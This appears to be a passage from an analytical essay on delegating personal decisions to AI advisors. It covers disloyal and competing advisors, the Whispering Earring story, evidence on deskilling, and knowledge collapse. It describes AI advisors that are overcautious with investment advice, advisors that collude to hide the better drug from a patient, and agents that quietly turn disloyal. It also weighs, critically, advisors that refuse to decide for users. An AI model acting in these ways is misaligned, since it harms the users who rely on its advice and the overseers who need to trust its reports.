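prediction = ρ × (own choice) + (1 − ρ) × (average person's choice) + r × b

Here b is the gap between the model's actual choice and the average person's. Someone with ρ = 0 and r = 1 predicts the model's choice perfectly. A higher ρ means she projects more of her own preferences onto the model, and a lower r means she overlooks more of b.

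Suppose Ruth would put 30% of her savings into shares, the average person 50% and the model 70%, so that b is 20. If ρ is 0.5 and r is 0.25, she expects the model to choose 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.25 × 20 = 45%. That is 15 percentage points above her ideal, but the model's actual choice will be 40 points above it.

Because of a mistake like this, an improvement to the model can leave Ruth worse off. Suppose we measure harm by the square of the error, and the time and effort of deciding for herself are equivalent to a harm of 200. She expects a harm of 15² = 225 from delegating, so she decides for herself. Then the developer improves the model, which now chooses 62%. She predicts that it will choose 43%, expects a harm of 13² = 169 and delegates. The actual harm is 32² = 1,024. She is worse off because the improvement reduced the harm she expected to below 200, while the actual harm was still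 far above it.

He et al. also point out that, among people who project their own preferences onto the model, those with unusual preferences may do better because they are less likely to delegate by mistake. Newer models may be closer to what people expect than GPT-4o was. Projection is harder to correct, since people who want different things can't all be right if each expects the same model to choose as they would.

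### Consulting several advisors

If users can't recognize a disloyal advisor, they might do better to consult several whose interests conflict. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that competition can serve a user as well as a perfectly loyal advisor would, even if every advisor is disloyal. The main condition is that some weighted mix of the advisors' aims approximately matches the user's:

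w₁U₁(a, y) + w₂U₂(a, y) + … + c ≈ u(a, y)

Here u is the value to the user of taking action a when the facts are y, and each U is the corresponding value to one advisor. The weights w can't be negative, and c is a constant.

Their example is a doctor who consults AI systems that drug companies sponsor. Suppose drug A is worth 6 to a patient and drug B is worth 5. Each company's advisor values the patient's benefit, but adds 4 if the doctor prescribes its own drug:

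| Prescription | Patient's benefit | Value to A's advisor | Value to B's advisor | Average of the advisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 6 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Drug B | 5 | 5 | 9 | 7 |

Neither advisor is loyal, and B's advisor wants the doctor to prescribe the worse drug. But the average of the two advisors' payoffs is always the patient's benefit plus 2, so their biases cancel out. If the doctor were about to prescribe drug B by mistake, A's advisor would gain 5 by showing her that drug A is better. On days when drug B is better, B's advisor has the same reason to speak up.

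The general proof works the same way. Collina and colleagues assume that one advisor could lead the user to her best decision by sharing what it knows. If she were settling for less, the weighted mix of the advisors' values would also be lower than it could be, so at least one advisor would gain by telling her everything. The situation is therefore stable only if she gets the best result. She doesn't average the recommendations, and she doesn't need to know the weights.

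This requires the user to understand how each advisor behaves and to respond perfectly. In another version of the result, she can deal with only one advisor, but she must first measure which one serves her best. Ruth buys one policy a year, so she can't measure that.

The condition fails if all the advisors share a bias. If both companies' advisors added 4 for drug A, every mix of them would favor drug A. This is why another broker's agent would give Ruth a poor second opinion. The condition also fails for an option that nobody profits from. If a cheap generic drug were slightly better than either brand, neither advisor would have much reason to mention it.

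To test how easily a good mix of advisors arises, Collina and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. They used one prompt to represent the user and up to 100 rewordings of it to represent imperfect advisors. The best mix matched the user substantially better than any single advisor did. But rewordings of one prompt tend to scatter around the original, whereas different companies' models may learn the same bias from similar training text.

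Research on AI investment advice suggests that shared leanings are a real problem. King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most of the models tested recommended safer portfolios than professional advisors did, with little reduction in long-term volatility. This could cost an investor up to £42,000 for every £100,000 over 20 years. An investor who consulted five overcautious models would mostly become more confident in the same mistake. The theorem doesn't protect against shared factual errors either, because it guarantees only what a loyal advisor with the same information could achieve.

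Collusion can defeat competition even when the condition holds. Suppose B's advisor adds 12 for its own drug instead of 4. A mix of three parts A's advisor to one part B's still matches the patient's interest, because it adds 3 for either drug. But B's advisor now values a prescription of drug B at 17 and one of drug A at 6, so it would gain 11 from a switch to drug B, while A's advisor would lose 5. B's advisor could pay A's advisor 7 to keep quiet, and both would gain while the patient got the worse drug. The theorem doesn't cover this, because it assumes that each advisor acts alone. With the original bonus of 4, B's advisor would gain only 3 from the switch, too little to cover A's loss.

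Ruth can still use the idea even if the theorem's conditions aren't met. She could show her agent's choice to an advisor that earns money from a rival insurer and ask what is wrong with it. That advisor has a motive to invent flaws as well as find real ones, so she should ask for evidence she can check, such as the page of the drug list where her drug is missing.

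## What is lost by deferring to a fully loyal advisor

Suppose that Ruth's agent is competent and loyal, and that she has excellent evidence of both. She then has only the fourth premise left to test, which is that nothing she loses by deferring outweighs the gain. By deferring on a single insurance policy, she gave up some privacy and the chance to learn about her local hospitals. She could lose much more by deferring on everything for years.

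Scott Alexander (2012), in *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, describes an extreme case of this in a short story now known as "The Whispering Earring". When somebody puts the earring on, it whispers, "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer ignores this, it never repeats the suggestion. After that, its advice is always better than what she would have thought of herself, though not always the best possible. It advises her first on major decisions, then on bedtimes and breakfast. Eventually it dictates single muscle movements in a language of hisses and clicks, which she follows by reflex.

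Wearers usually end up rich and much loved, with large families, and none of the 274 on record regretted following the earring's advice. But a visiting sage learns from the priests who prepare the dead that in the wearers' brains, the neocortex, the part most involved in reasoning and language, had wasted away. He talks to the earring for two hours, then recommends locking it in the deepest vault.

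### Does the wearer survive?

On the usual reading, the wearer's life goes very well, as the earring promised, but she is no longer the one living it. In 2026, users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, argued over whether this reading is right. One user, Dentosal, treated the story as a warning about relying on Claude to plan one's day and get started on tasks.

*Contra The Usual Interpretation Of "The Whispering Earring"* replied that the wearer may survive inside the earring. Someone whose neocortex has wasted away can't plan a career or remember her children's birthdays, so the earring must be doing both for her. To do this in a way that suits her, it must contain a very detailed model of her memories and values. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that psychological continuity is what matters in survival. If he is right, the wearer has survived by moving from her brain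 to better hardware.

The usual reading assumes that doing one's own deliberating is part of living one's life, so no result can replace it. The rival reading assumes that continuity of memory and values is enough and that the earring preserves it. To do that, the earring has to run the wearer's mind, not just predict what will please her. The story doesn't settle whether it does. A waiter can always know what a regular customer wants without containing a copy of her mind, but a waiter who could run her whole life might contain one.

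Alexander tested the first of these assumptions on a reader who didn't care who lived such a life as long as somebody did. He asked whether the reader would swallow a worm that would eat their brain, absorb its goals and then live a similar but better life. Anyone who accepts the rival reading should probably say yes.

The essay explains the earring's first piece of advice as something like informed consent, since many people would regard what follows as death. But the story also says that nobody on record disobeyed the earring without regretting it. Taken literally, this includes everyone who kept it on. (Alexander may not have intended this. According to a follow-up quoted in *The Whispering Earring (Scott Alexander)*, an online discussion, the parable was about the danger of becoming too powerful oneself.)

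Both sides could agree about current AI systems. The essay grants that Dentosal may be right about Claude in practice, because present models are neither perfectly competent nor known to be loyal, and that real brains don't waste away from disuse as they do in the story. Ruth's losses would be less dramatic, and they don't depend on a theory of personal identity.

### Authorship of one's life

Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* argues that a good life consists partly of choosing, making mistakes and developing judgment, so a person who received perfect results without doing these things would remain undeveloped. Commitments to family and friends also change if somebody else decides on them. For example, Marek's mother would mind learning that he visits her every Sunday only because an app tells him to, even though she gets the same visits.

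The essay also presents the opposing case. People eat too much, neglect the future and fall for the wrong partners. If they are happier when a system chooses for them, their attachment to choosing may be just another bias. *Contra The Usual Interpretation* similarly suggests that the story's admirers treat effort as a virtue, when people may have put up with it only because they lacked good advice. Its author takes stimulants for ADHD and regards the more focused person he becomes as fully himself.

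Each side is right about some choices. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that a chess player who copied a computer's moves would win more games, but would be bored, cheating or both. Another wanted to solve sudoku puzzles himself, which nobody else can do for him. In these cases, making the choices is part of what the person wants, so even a perfect advisor can't provide it. But hardly anyone wants to compare a hundred insurance deductibles for its own sake, so little is lost by letting an advisor do it.

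I think a better argument for authorship comes from cases where a person's interest isn't settled until she chooses. A commenter in the online discussion asked whether he was the one who loves cake or the one who wants to be in shape, and predicted that the earring would soon go insane. Suppose Dina is torn between her company and a safe job. After five years as a founder she would care about independence, after five years in the job she would care about her evenings, and either way she would be glad of her choice. A competent advisor can predict both outcomes, but there may be no fact about which is better *for her*. If it picks anyway, it has chosen her values as well as her job. She could still let it pick, as people sometimes let a coin decide, but its superior judgment would not be a reason to do so.

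Someone who chooses her own goals and delegates the work remains the author of her life only if she can also revise her instructions. In *The Diamond Earrings*, the essayist Gwern's variation on Alexander's story, the wearer gives the earring commands once, and for a year it makes her body carry them out. Athletes and scholars get astonishing results, then collapse in tears when the year is over. They chose their goals freely but couldn't change their minds during the year.

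### Skill and understanding

The best-known field evidence that people lose skills to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021, after which doctors used it for some examinations but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

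The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average. One possible explanation for the drop is that doctors who expect the software to mark growths search the screen less thoroughly. An earlier study found that doctors' eyes move less when they use the software.

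But the study was observational, and the patients examined before and after differed somewhat. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for these differences but didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination also stayed about the same. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skills this way.

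A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
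|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results changed detectably from before AI to after it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other patients at the time, and that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls another study reassuring. According to Pedersen and colleagues, that study ran for three years and also found no decline without AI. However, doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

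The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one. The data for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The AI also didn't help these doctors find more polyps, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

Even if the Polish loss is real, it may be worth accepting. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. If AI raises detection by 8 percentage points when it is running, and being used to it lowers detection by 6 when it isn't, patients gain overall as long as doctors have it for more than about 43% of examinations. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors in such trials may already have been doing worse without AI because they had got used to it. If that accounted for 6 of the 8 points, the true gain would be only 2, and doctors would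 need AI for more than 75% of examinations. Zhou considers this hard to establish from the existing trials.

Experiments on ordinary users show losses after a much shorter time. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which was removed without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, those who had used AI solved 57% of these last problems, compared with 74% for the others. But more weak participants may have remained in the AI group than in the other group. In a second experiment, which included a test beforehand and analyzed results from 585 people, the gap was smaller, at 71% against 77%.

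The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between the groups. They were also paid the same however they did, so giving up didn't reduce their pay. Missing fifteen minutes of practice is also different from losing a skill they already had.

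People lose little by deferring to a loyal agent when a skill is only useful for getting the answer. They have always let skills go once they stopped needing them. Few drivers can repair an engine, and Ruth doesn't need to be good at reading drug lists if a loyal agent will always read them for her. But understanding often has other uses. If Ruth knows which hospitals her plan covers, she can tell the ambulance crew.

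### Noticing a later betrayal

That reply depends on the word "always". The developer could update the agent next year, or an insurer could buy the broker. Ruth's evidence of loyalty would then be out of date, and by deferring she may have lost the ability to tell whether her advisor is still loyal.

Suppose the agent turns disloyal and costs her $300 a year. If she compares plans often enough to have a 50% chance of noticing each year, she will lose $600 on average before she finds out. If she has forgotten how to compare plans and has a 10% chance of noticing, she will lose $3,000 on average. Someone who defers about everything loses even more, because she has no area left in which her judgment is good enough to test the advisor's.

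One answer is to have someone else monitor the advisor. Passengers can't tell whether a pilot is getting careless, but airlines and regulators can. This works if the specialists who do the monitoring keep practicing without the system they check. Otherwise, they lose the same skills as the users.

Users can also protect themselves with little effort. The essay *Tools for deferring gracefully* recommends giving an advisor "stewardship, not authority", which means keeping a record of its performance and being ready to take back control. It also suggests deciding in advance what would make a user stop deferring. Ruth could decide to stop if she ever gets a bill for a drug that the agent said was covered. She needs no expertise to notice such a bill, but this test wouldn't expose an agent that only picks slightly worse plans.

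One of Alexander's readers had a stricter plan. He would wear the earring for a day or two each week, and take it off for a month if it ever told him to do something he could see no plausible reason for. This would keep him in practice, but he would also reject the advice he most needed, since a much better judge will sometimes be right for reasons he can't see.

### What happens when everybody defers

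Ten acquaintances each tell Dina that a certain market is about to grow. The chance that they are right depends on how they formed their opinions, but she hears the same ten opinions in each case. If each acquaintance is right 60% of the time on such questions and they reached their views independently, the odds that they are right are 1.5¹⁰ to 1, a probability of about 98%. If nine are repeating what the tenth said, the probability is 60%. If all ten asked the same AI system, which is right 90% of the time, the probability is 90%.

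*Tools for deferring gracefully* warns that chains of deference produce this kind of false consensus, because people repeat a judgment without saying where they got it and their listeners count it several times. It recommends naming the source and separating one's own contribution from what one has borrowed. An acquaintance could tell Dina, "ChatGPT expects growth, and my own two customers are ordering less." The news about the customers is more useful to her than hearing ChatGPT's forecast again.

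If people stop investigating for themselves, there may also be less knowledge to share. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how stocks and bonds work, and knowledge of one's own situation. People who make an effort to learn about their own situation also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. AI advice about a person's situation replaces some of that effort. Each user gains at first, but general knowledge shrinks. This makes effort less rewarding for the next generation, so they make even less of it.

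Loyal advice doesn't prevent this. Suppose that 1,000 people can each work out a question or ask an AI system. Asking saves each person $10 worth of effort, but what that person would have learned by working it out is worth two cents to each of the others, or about $20 in total. A loyal advisor should tell each person to ask, because the loss falls on the others. If everyone asks, each person saves $10 and loses about $20.

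In the full model, general knowledge can disappear if the AI is accurate enough and people readily cut their effort. Welfare is usually highest at an intermediate level of accuracy, so Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar consider deliberately making AI advice less precise. They cite falling activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, as evidence that a similar loss of knowledge has begun. But programmers used to ask a lot of repetitive questions there, and the fall may be mostly in those, which add little to general knowledge.

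Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that in the model everyone in a generation is identical and generations never overlap. Real societies have grandparents who pass on what they know, and some people who enjoy finding things out whether or not it benefits them. Including them would change the results about collapse. This makes me doubt the prediction that knowledge could vanish, but other people still lose something when somebody stops learning.

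AI systems can also help by pooling what people discover, which always raises welfare in the model, but how they pool it matters. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, find that replacing several specialized systems with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one subject. Cosmos Institute argues more broadly that a society becomes fragile when too many people follow one decision rule, because nobody is trying the alternatives. A loyal advisor would give people different advice because they want different things, but its mistakes about the world would be the same for everyone.

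### An advisor that declines to decide

A fully loyal advisor should be able to foresee most of these losses. Liu and colleagues point out that good mentors sometimes refuse to give an answer because they care about how the student will manage without them, while current AI systems hardly ever refuse for that reason. An advisor that counted everything Ruth would lose might choose her insurance, give her only hints about her budget, and refuse to say whether she should move to another state. Its willingness to decide would then be evidence that she loses little by letting it decide. That seems to make the fourth premise redundant, because an advisor that takes too much away from its user isn't fully loyal to her.

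I think this mostly shifts the problem to defining Ruth's interest. If her interest is whatever she asks for, the advisor will decide anything she likes. If it is whatever is good for her, the advisor may refuse to help even when she has thought it over and would rather have the evening free. The best default was what she would want on reflection, but deferring can change what she would want. Ruth might now be horrified at never making another decision, but after twenty years of excellent advice she might not miss making them. The advisor has to choose between her earlier and later views, and its own advice helped to produce the later one.

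It would be safer to consult her before she starts to defer, and regularly afterward. The earring does warn its wearer beforehand, but only once, when she doesn't yet know what she would be giving up.

Even a good definition of the user's interest leaves out what other people lose. The advisor in the example with 1,000 people was right to tell each of them to ask, because the $20 loss was spread over everyone else. It would decline to answer only if its users cared about the common stock of knowledge, or if its developer had told it to give some weight to third parties. A developer that did so would also have to accept losing customers to a rival whose advisor always answers.

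### Choosing a route and choosing a spouse

How much these losses matter depends on the decision. When Dina lets an app choose her route to the dentist, she gives up no authorship that matters to her. She may get worse at finding her way, which matters if her phone dies in the mountains. If the app starts sending her past its sponsors' restaurants, she can compare it with another app the same afternoon. The largest loss is probably collective, because an app that sends every driver down the same side street will cause a traffic jam there.

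Now suppose that she asks an AI system whether to marry her boyfriend, Tomas. He would presumably want the choice to be hers, rather than the result of a model's 94% confidence. Marriage also changes what a person cares about, so there may be no right answer for the advisor to find. Working out what she wants from him teaches her things she will need once they are married. If the advice is bad, she may not find out for ten years, and she will never see how the other choice would have turned out. And if one system judged every couple by the same mistaken idea of a good match, few of the couples it wrongly rejected would marry, so there would be little evidence of the mistake.

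She can still use the advisor. It could suggest topics that couples often forget to discuss before they marry, such as money and children, and leave her and Tomas to discuss them. It could also check whether Tomas is already married, since she gains nothing by finding that out herself.
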